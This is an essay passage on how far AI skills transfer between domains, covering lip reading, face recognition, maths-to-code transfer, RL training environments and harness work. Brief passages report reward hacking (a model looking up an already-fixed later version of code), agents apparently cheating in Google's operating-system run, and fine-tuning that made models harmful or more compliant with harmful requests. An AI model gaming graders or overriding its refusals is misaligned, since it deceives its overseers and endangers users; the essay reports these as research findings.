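A system that learned both lip-reading and face recognition might use the same internal parts for both or develop separate parts for each. People have both skills, and brain damage sometimes removes only one. Campbell, Landis and Regard (1986), in *Face recognition and lipreading*, described a patient with damage to the right side of the brain who could no longer recognise faces but could still lip-read. Another patient, with damage to the left side, could recognise faces but could no longer lip-read.

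Without the second patient, researchers could have concluded that face recognition was simply the harder skill and so the first to fail. Because each skill can fail without the other, the brain must handle them at least partly separately. The two skills could still share earlier steps, such as working out the shape of the face, if the damage affected only later ones.

Later cases suggest that movement is part of the explanation. In *Speechreading in the akinetopsic patient, L.M.*, Campbell, Zihl and colleagues (1997) tested a woman who had lost most of her perception of movement and sometimes saw moving objects as a series of still ones. Her face recognition was normal, and she made no errors in identifying vowels from about 40 photographs of mouths. But she got only about half of two-syllable utterances right, compared with 97% for people of a similar age. When a computer-generated face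 silently spoke numbers, she recognised three of 19 (16%), while two comparison subjects got 63% and 56%.

Campbell and colleagues contrast her with the patient H.J.A., who could not identify faces or mouth shapes in still pictures but could identify both when they moved. What each patient could do depended mainly on whether the face was still or moving, and less on whether the task involved identity or speech. This resembles the difference between a lip-reading model and a face recogniser that averages its frames.

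The evidence from single patients may also exaggerate how separate the skills are, because researchers are more likely to publish striking cases. Albonico, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Facial identity and facial speech processing in developmental prosopagnosia*, studied people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces. These people could identify speech from faces, but most used this information less than normal or combined it with sound in an unusual way. Similarly, *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, a study of 64 patients with damage to visual areas of the brain, notes that larger samples have shown more overlap between deficits in recognising written words and faces than single cases did.

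Artificial networks allow a more controlled experiment, because researchers can switch off any part. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one network on faces, another on objects, and a third on both. The features learned by each single-task network worked poorly for the other task. The third network did about as well on each task as the network trained only for that task.

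Dobs and colleagues then switched off the third network's most important filters for face recognition. Its face recognition declined much more than its object recognition. When they switched off the most important object filters instead, object recognition declined more. The early layers served both tasks, while the later layers had largely divided into separate parts for faces and objects, although nothing in the design required this.

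One network can therefore match two specialists by becoming partly specialised internally. This evidence comes from faces and objects, so the result might differ for identity and lip reading, which both use the same faces. But the evidence fits the earlier argument that those two tasks conflict only near the output.

An engineer could also have a chatbot call a separate lip reader and face recogniser through its harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and prompts. The combined system would do both jobs as well as the specialists, but it would not show that one set of weights can.

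### Programming, mathematics and scientific data

Generalist models have done much better against specialists in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, is a general model trained to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with further training on programming and a strategy that engineers designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and used hand-written rules to choose which to submit. The third, o3, is a later general model that worked without these contest-specific rules.

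On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 was rated 1,673, o1-ioi 2,214 and o3 2,724. In the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it around the middle of the human contestants. On the same problems with the same limit, o3 later scored 396, above the threshold for a gold medal.

Specialisation helped a great deal when the underlying model was the same, as the difference between o1 and o1-ioi shows. The next general model, o3, then overtook o1-ioi. But o3 also had more training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, including programming, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. A fairer comparison would give o3 the same contest-specific additions and measure how much they still helped.

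Google DeepMind's results in mathematics follow a similar pattern. In 2024, its specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point below a gold medal. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits.

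The scores aren't directly comparable because the problems differed between the two years. The 2025 system was also not purely general, since DeepMind gave it extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and some general hints about olympiad problems. AlphaProof still has the advantage that a computer can verify its proofs, while experts had to mark Gemini's by hand.

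Broad pretraining within one scientific field doesn't guarantee that a model will beat simpler ones. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared large models pretrained for genetics, satellite images and forecasting with much simpler models that learned only from the labelled data for each task. After careful tuning, ordinary convolutional networks matched or beat the pretrained models in genetics and satellite imaging, and a simple formula that predicts each value from earlier ones did so in forecasting. Developers of the large models had often compared them with weaker alternatives.

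### What decides who wins

As in the earlier transfer experiments, broad training helps less when a task has plenty of labelled data, as face recognition does. Sony and colleagues cite earlier work in which, when data were limited, a general model fine-tuned for face recognition did better than a network trained from scratch.

A general model's performance also depends on whether its training exercises the skill. Language models learn from text that contains many programs and mathematical arguments, and further training in these areas is easy because developers can check many answers automatically. Few image captions require a model to decide whether two photos of strangers show the same person. Videos of speech could teach lip reading, but a model that also receives the soundtrack can mostly rely on the sound instead.

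Whether a general model is good enough can also depend on the accuracy required. Qwen2-VL-7B's 93% on ordinary photographs might be enough to sort a family album. A border control system can allow perhaps no more than one false match in 10,000, and at that level the general models do far worse than the specialists.

Many of these comparisons depend on timing. A specialist built on this year's general model will often beat that model, and next year's general model may beat both. This has happened in programming, but the face tests show no such trend so far. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, averaged 76.6%, while the older Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 81.1%. Newer general models seem to overtake specialists mainly where developers have trained them on the skill or something close to it.

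## Does training a language model on one kind of problem improve it at others?

Language models are a hard case for the argument from narrowness. They are pretrained only to predict the next piece of text, but doing this well takes many abilities. To complete "17 + 25 =", a model needs arithmetic, and to continue a computer program, it needs to follow what the code does. A model that can both add and program may have learned each ability from its own examples, or learning one may have helped with the other. The finished model's scores can't show which happened.

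Researchers test this by training a pretrained model further on one kind of problem and comparing its scores on other kinds before and after. They mostly use mathematics problems for the training because a computer can easily check the answers.

### Two ways to train a model further

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a question with a written answer and learns to predict that answer piece by piece. The loss is the negative logarithm of each correct piece's probability, summed over the answer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the exact wording of the answer, which often comes from a larger model.

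In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers, the model writes several answers of its own to each question, and a program rewards the correct ones. A common version compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, they don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. RL therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding already.

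### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 14 billion weights. They used the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems for both methods. For SFT, they had a larger Qwen model write out its reasoning and kept only the responses with the right final answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

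| Kind of test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, programming, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues give 60.0 for RL in the middle row, but the four scores they list average 51.0. Much of the gain in that row comes from the planning test. On the other three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with RL but only to 37.5 with SFT. The programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with RL and fell to 21.9 with SFT.

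SFT seems to have made the model reason at length even when the task didn't require it. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, they found 158 places where the SFT model chose a word that the original model ranked differently, compared with 14 for the RL model. In the SFT model, many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

They also tested more than 20 publicly available models and gave each a "transferability index", the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. RL models consistently scored higher, but the index can be misleading when starting scores are low. A second SFT model, trained on answers without long reasoning, had an index of 742 for other reasoning, compared with 80 for the RL model, although it improved less. Its mathematics scores barely rose, and its planning score went from 10.7 to 69.3,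 a gain of 548%.

Later experiments suggest that SFT did badly partly because the training was too short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Scores on several other tests fell at first but rose above their starting level after eight passes.

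Ren and colleagues also trained the model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows percentage scores after eight passes.

| Test | Before | Mathematics training | Countdown training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 66.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
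| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 |

Countdown contains no science, so the game can't have taught the model the facts it needed for the science questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general procedures, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. When they trained it on programming instead, its AIME score rose to 60.3%, a gain 89% as large as the one from training on mathematics.

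These procedures helped only models that already had enough knowledge to use them. The same mathematics data produced broad gains in the model with 14 billion weights, smaller gains in the models with 4 and 8 billion, and little or no gain in the one with 1.7 billion. Countdown training raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The amount of data also affects the comparison. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RL usually trains on several responses to each problem, while SFT gets one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tests. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT scored lower than RL with one response per problem, but about the same with roughly 138,000 responses, the number RL had used.

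The most useful responses for SFT in that experiment came mainly from the model already trained with RL. SFT can evidently pass on what RL produced, but the experiment doesn't show that SFT could have achieved the same result without RL.

### How much of the gain is answer format?

A model can give the right answer and still score zero because the scoring program can't find it. This seems to have affected some of Hou and colleagues' results. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, about what guessing would give. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on responses from a larger model lowered it to 1.1%. A score so far below chance probably means most of the answers were in the wrong format. MMLU-Pro and two other tests with low starting scores account for about eight of the ten points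 that reinforcement learning added to the average.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems. The score rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to the untrained model's failure to follow the answer template, and credits only the later gain, from 55% to 65%, to transfer.

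Format is a less convincing explanation for Ren and colleagues' results. Their model already got 44.1% on the science test, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and still gained 19 points.

### Which domains benefit from the others?

Mathematics, programming and science may be unusually favourable cases. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a dataset of 92,000 problems covering those three domains as well as logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. For each domain, they used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems.

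Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on problems from other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on those directly. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Within mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped more on easier tests than on hard ones.

A copy of the model trained on all six domains together did about as well on most tests as the copies trained on a single domain, and sometimes better. It was trained on the same 3,000 problems as each single-domain copy, plus 15,000 from the other five domains, so the domains barely interfered with one another.

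Cheng and colleagues then trained models of both sizes on the full dataset. The table compares their 32-billion-weight model with two others that started from the same pretrained model but were trained mainly on mathematics.

| Test | Guru-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 50.6 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
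| HiTab (tables) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Guru-32B on this science test, although Guru's training included science. But training on mathematics barely helped with the logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on. The gap in scores may exaggerate the difference in reasoning, because the puzzle test gives partial credit, so even random guesses in the right format should earn more than 1%. The three models also had different training data and settings, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with 3,000 problems per domain.

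Cheng and colleagues think the difference between domains comes from pretraining. Qwen2.5 had probably seen a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so further training in any domain could help it use that knowledge. It had probably seen less of the other three domains. They cite earlier work in which models, especially Qwen's, improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, which is hard to explain unless the models already had the ability.

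They also counted how many problems each model could solve given many attempts at each. On AIME, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with its RL-trained version at 64 attempts, which suggests that RL had mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On the zebra puzzles, the RL-trained model solved problems that the original didn't solve within the attempts allowed. At 32 billion weights, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME too, so RL may add more to larger models.

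*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the responses, improved a model's mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems did. It found weaker transfer in the other direction. Performance on open-ended requests improved most when the training prompts were also open-ended, and the improvement depended on having a model score the responses.

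Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues restricted the mathematics data to mostly hard problems, the 7-billion-weight model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### The same task with different rules

Changing one rule of a familiar task is a narrower test than moving to a new subject. A model that had learned a general method should only need to apply the new rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks with GPT-4 and three other models of the time. They asked for sums in base 9, where 27 + 15 is 43, and for chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also invented a version of the programming language Python that counts items from one instead of zero.

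The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Separate, simpler questions showed that GPT-4 had usually understood the new rule. Addition was more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that familiarity explains the difference, because 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in addition but did not close it.

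An altered task can also be slightly harder in itself, and people would probably be slower in base 9 too. All four models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The method is still useful, and researchers have since used it to study how further training affects performance when the rules change.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model with 11 billion weights, on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". The researchers also changed the colour of the cards and the city between training and test. All the training started from a version of the model that had already had some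 SFT.

| What changed | Before | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Direction words (streets described in text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The second row counts individual steps, not complete routes. RL improved every score, though by only 3.5 points on the new card values, while SFT lowered them all.

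The SFT models may have kept the skill but stopped following the new instructions. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 98% of the time. When the instructions renamed the moves with numbers, letters or symbols, it scored zero. When the researchers gave it the numbered instructions but accepted the old words as correct, it succeeded 93% of the time.

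The instructions never varied during training, so the model did not need to learn to use them. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example, success with unfamiliar names rose to 84–92%. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised success to 97–100%, compared with 55–76% for reinforcement learning.

Written reasoning mattered more in the card game. After training on varied card values, Qwen2.5-7B was tested with jacks, queens and kings worth 11, 12 and 13. It scored 7% if the training examples gave only answers and 89% if they included reasoning. Training with RL gave 80%. However, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning came from a model already trained on the task with RL.

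### When behaviour spreads further than skill

Some narrow training has had surprisingly broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code, which an attacker could exploit. According to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

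Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the insecure code alone can't explain the change. It probably mattered that the model was giving unsafe code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

A tendency to behave in a certain way may spread more easily than a skill because the model can already produce the behaviour. Pretraining text includes both helpful and hostile writing, so further training only has to change how likely each is. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a hostile answer 1% of the time, so the natural logarithm of the odds is about −4.6. If training adds 4 to that number for every prompt, the probability rises to roughly 35%, whether the question is about cooking or politics. A general shift like this couldn't teach the model to read chest X-rays if it had never learned anything about them.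 Betley and colleagues' comparisons don't establish that the change they observed happened this way.

In a milder example, Ren and colleagues found that training models on mathematics with long reasoning made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the training problems contained none. Phrases that excused a harmful answer, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. When the models were trained on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning, the figure was 31.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their tendency to refuse as another obstacle.

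The same habit could explain part of the gain in programming and science. Checking an answer and trying another approach are tendencies as well as skills, and a model can apply them to any subject it already knows something about.

### What counts as an unseen domain?

All these claims about transfer depend on what was in the models' pretraining data, which developers rarely disclose in full. If the data included the test questions, a model may be recalling answers. Researchers call this contamination and can reduce it by writing new questions, as Cheng and colleagues did for the zebra puzzles.

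Testing a model on new questions doesn't show that the domain is new to it, because it may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles in pretraining. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know how often their altered rules had appeared in the training text. Cheng and colleagues' explanation of why some domains benefit more has the same weakness, because they had to infer what Qwen2.5 had been trained on.

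Hernandez and colleagues controlled the pretraining, so they could add more Python to it and check whether hidden Python explained their transfer results. The recent experiments on reasoning started from models that other organisations had trained. Many used Qwen models, although Ren and colleagues found similar late gains in models from IBM and Google. None of these controlled comparisons used a model with more than 32 billion weights, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

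Comparing the same model before and after training avoids part of the problem. In several of these experiments, training on mathematics improved programming, whatever the models had seen earlier. But the training may have taught them something new about programming, or only made what they already knew easier to use. Either would make a better programming assistant, but the second would not count against the argument from narrowness, because the model would still have needed the programming data it received in pretraining.

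## How much work does each new domain take?

According to premise 2 of the argument from narrowness, each new domain needs its own data and engineering. The table shows what that work includes for lip reading and face recognition.

| Part of the work | Lip reading | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Data | video of people talking | several photographs of each of many people |
| Labels | transcripts | names |
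| Input processing | find the face, align it, crop the mouth | find the face, align it, crop the whole face |
| Model | layers that follow movement, and a text decoder | an image network, with a loss that groups photographs by person |
| Harness | software that cuts long video into clips | a store of known faces and a similarity threshold |
| Testing | new speakers, vocabularies and camera angles | new ages, poses and ethnic groups, at very low false-match rates |
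| Deployment | cameras with enough frames per second | privacy law, and a threshold that suits each use |

Lip reading and face recognition share little beyond finding and aligning the face, so a developer who has built one system still has to do most of the work in this list for the other. But the amount of work in each row can change. Labelling is the easiest to compare because researchers report how many labels they used.

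### Labelled data

A lip-reading network that Makino and colleagues trained on 31,000 hours of transcribed video had a word error rate of 33.6% on LRS3, according to Zhang, Wan and Pan's 2022 comparison. AV-HuBERT, which first learns from talking videos without transcripts, reached 32.5% in Shi and colleagues' original paper with only 30 transcribed hours. This is a slightly better result with about a thousandth of the transcribed video. If a person needs four hours to transcribe one hour of speech, 31,000 hours would take about 62 years of full-time work, and 30 hours would take three weeks.

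This comparison overstates what pretraining saved. AV-HuBERT also used 1,759 hours of video without transcripts, which someone had to collect and crop. A smaller version of the network, pretrained on 433 hours, had a word error rate of 51.7% after training on the same 30 transcribed hours.

Supervised lip readers also improved in the meantime. Jain and Harte list two versions of Auto-AVSR, both trained entirely on transcribed video. One reached 24.6% with 1,759 hours and the other 20.3% with 3,291 hours, about a ninth of what Makino and colleagues used. In *Auto-AVSR*, Ma and colleagues (2023) produced most of those transcripts with little work by running existing speech recognisers on the soundtracks. A model from one domain can therefore supply the labels for another, even if it can't do the new task itself.

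Face recognition still uses very large labelled collections. ArcFace's main training set had 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) contains 260 million images of 4 million people, gathered from the web, and its cleaned version has 42 million images of 2 million people. Zhu and colleagues cleaned the data with a face recogniser instead of checking the names by hand. The recogniser removed pictures that didn't match the others under the same name, and they then trained a better recogniser on what remained and repeated the process.

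These photographs would not help much with lip reading, because they contain no movement. So premise 2 is right that the two domains need separate data, but people no longer need to write most of the labels for either one.

Developers can also reuse one another's training. Zhang, Wan and Pan started from weights that Shi and colleagues had published after the fourth of AV-HuBERT's five rounds of pretraining, and ran only the last rounds themselves. They also gave the network the whole face, which let them skip finding landmarks and cropping the mouth in training and in use.

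### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe progress in computing methods as a "ladder of generality". Each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, and increases the range of tasks that a given amount of effort can cover. On the lowest rung, engineers build special hardware for each task. Programmable computers let them change the task without building a new machine, and computers that store their programs in memory let them do it by loading new software. The table lists the higher rungs.

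| Rung | What a new task requires | Lip reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | labelled examples and hand-chosen measurements | early systems compressed mouth images with standard formulas |
| Deep learning | many labelled examples | 31,000 transcribed hours for a WER of 33.6% |
| Pretrained models | fewer labelled examples | 30 transcribed hours for a WER of 32.5% |
| Prompted models | a description in words | no published test |

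The lip-reading figures fit the ladder, although better designs and a larger network account for some of the difference between the two middle rows. No one has reported lip reading reaching the top rung. Face recognition has reached it in that a user can ask Qwen2-VL-7B whether two photographs show the same person, but this model made about seven times as many errors as a specialist model. The user therefore avoids almost all the work only if that accuracy is acceptable.

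Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the effort to keep falling in every domain. They contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve through a loop in which a better system gathers better data. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little each round. Lip reading is closer to AlphaZero, because videos of speech are plentiful and a wrong word during training hurts no one.

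Social media companies use increasingly general machine learning methods to recommend posts, but the rest of the product can still contain around a million lines of hand-written code. Switching to a more general method may not change that code.

The ladder measures the effort of adding a task, which leaves out the cost of building the pretrained model in the first place. Suppose pretraining costs F, adapting the model to each task costs c, and building a specialist from scratch costs s. For n tasks, pretraining is cheaper when

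F + n·c < n·s, or n > F / (s − c).

In an invented example, pretraining costs $1 million (F), adapting the pretrained model to each task costs $10,000 (c), and building a model from scratch for each task costs $100,000 (s). Pretraining is then cheaper overall from the twelfth task. A company that wants a single lip reader might do better without it, unless someone else has already published the weights. Premise 2 compares the costs of tasks as if developers paid for each one separately, but once the tasks share F, the relevant cost of a new domain is c.

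### Places to practise

For language models that use software on a person's behalf, c increasingly consists of reinforcement-learning (RL) environments. An environment is a setting in which the model can act, such as a copy of a holiday-rental website. Each task in it has a prompt, such as a request to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a grader that scores the result.

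Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, collected information from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. The table gives the prices they report.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000, according to one interviewee |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
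| Exclusive use | four to five times the ordinary price |

Computing power adds about $2,400 per task during training, according to an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. A $300,000 copy of a program, with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, would cost $600,000 to build and another $720,000 to train on. That is a lot to spend on one program, but a successful model could then use that program for millions of customers.

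Total spending by AI companies on environments is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investment firm's analysis, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, though growing quickly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million.

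Even $1 billion would be small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. Bad tasks waste computing power that costs more than the tasks do, so companies have a good reason to pay for good ones.

Quality is also the hardest part to scale. A model may find a way to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Developers often have to revise a grader many times before it can resist this. According to one founder, experts who can write tasks aren't especially hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may also secretly have a language model write the tasks.

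The kind of work has changed along with the amount. One founder told Barber and Denain that creating tasks depends more on domain knowledge and prompting skill than on machine-learning skill. A new domain once needed engineers to design measurements and people to label examples, but may now need an accountant who can write a difficult spreadsheet task and specify exactly what a correct answer looks like.

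### Paying for skills one by one

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, regards this spending as a sign of weak generalisation, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless to train them on Excel and web browsers in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

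Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a network could easily be trained to solve it. Patel agrees but thinks the researcher missed the point. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each would rarely be worthwhile.

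One objection is that teaching a model a skill once is more efficient than having it relearn the skill for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend heavily on company-specific skills. Others reply that AI companies need to train models in specific skills only until they build an automated AI researcher, which can then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve it, and points out that an AI researcher wouldn't need to be taught to make PowerPoint slides.

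The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company might buy Excel tasks because its model fails at Excel, or because the model succeeds 80% of the time and customers want 99%. Barber and Denain's interviewees usually want a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, before training starts, since RL learns nothing from a task the model always fails. RL environments therefore mostly make a model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do, and the initial ability must come from somewhere else.

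His point about slides is stronger. A new employee may need only a few corrections to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, while RL may need dozens of attempts at each of many tasks. The problem is smaller for common tools, because one round of training can serve every customer.

Supporters of the current approach reply that enough separate skills may add up to a general one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that RL is improving models across a wide variety of tasks, just as pretraining did. He compares the present situation to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, according to Summify's summary of the interview. Early models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly to other kinds of writing, and models trained on text from across the web did much better. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* makes a similar prediction and estimates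 that models will need tens of thousands of years of practice.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this being true, and steady improvement on practised tasks doesn't show that a model will improve at others. Amodei describes scores that rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If ten times the training raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% would take another tenfold increase. A method that needs so much more training for each gain needs a lot of transfer between tasks to cover the whole economy.

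There is some evidence of transfer between environments. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. After one pass through the training tasks, the model GLM 4.6 solved 36.8% of new tasks in the same organisation, up from 25.4%. The workshop version, *Corecraft*, also reports smaller gains on two outside tests, 7.4% on retail customer service and 4.5% on calling software functions, but both tests involve skills that the model had practised. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so an independent replication would be useful.

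Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that adding more tasks to the same environments won't be enough, because a model can then rely on rules that never change. They want environments with more varied rules. If they are right, the reply to Patel implies more work, since developers would have to keep building new environments instead of adding easily made tasks to existing ones.

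A cheaper approach may be to train a model on the controls that many programs share. Microsoft trained a model with 9 billion weights in twelve simulated worlds. Ten imitated applications, and the other two each gave the model practice with a single control, such as a date picker, in many different forms. The model's score rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, within fourteen points of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4. Nearly every booking site has a date picker, so learning to use one could help in many domains. Microsoft also found that the simulations had to be highly realistic, which may help explain why a buyer would pay $300,000 for a good copy when a basic one costs $20,000.

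### Work on the harness

Developers can also improve a model's results without changing its weights. A hypothetical model might score 60% on a set of unfamiliar computer games with a plain harness and 95% with one that also manages its context, which is what the model keeps in view during a long task. For instance, the harness could replace a record of old moves with a summary.

How much work the gain implies for a new domain depends on how the harness came about. Keeping track of a long record is also useful in programming and office work, so if the developer had already built the context management for those purposes, the games would have needed almost no extra work. If engineers had adjusted it until the games went well, the 35 points would partly reflect engineering for this domain. The two scores alone can't show which happened, and testing the same harness on a different set of long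 tasks would be more informative.

In May 2026, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. The harness gave agents specialised roles. Google had added one of these, to detect cheating, after agents in an earlier run appeared to cheat. Google didn't say how many attempts the prompt had taken or whether the harness would work as well on other software. The $916.92 covers the model's output but not the time of the people who wrote the prompt and prepared the harness, which could easily have cost more.

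### Radiology and the cost of deployment

In medical imaging, much work can remain after a network performs well in the laboratory. By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, about three quarters of them in radiology.

Most of these devices have a narrow purpose. For instance, Viz.ai's stroke software, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks one type of brain scan for a suspected blockage in a large blood vessel and alerts a specialist if it finds one. A radiologist reading the same scan would also look for bleeding, tumours and anything else unusual. To cover all of this with software, a hospital would need many such devices or a much broader one.

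Part of this narrowness is legal. A company has to provide evidence for each use it claims, so it may seek clearance for one condition even if its network can detect ten. The length of the FDA's list is therefore a better measure of how many uses companies have tested than of how many separate networks they needed.

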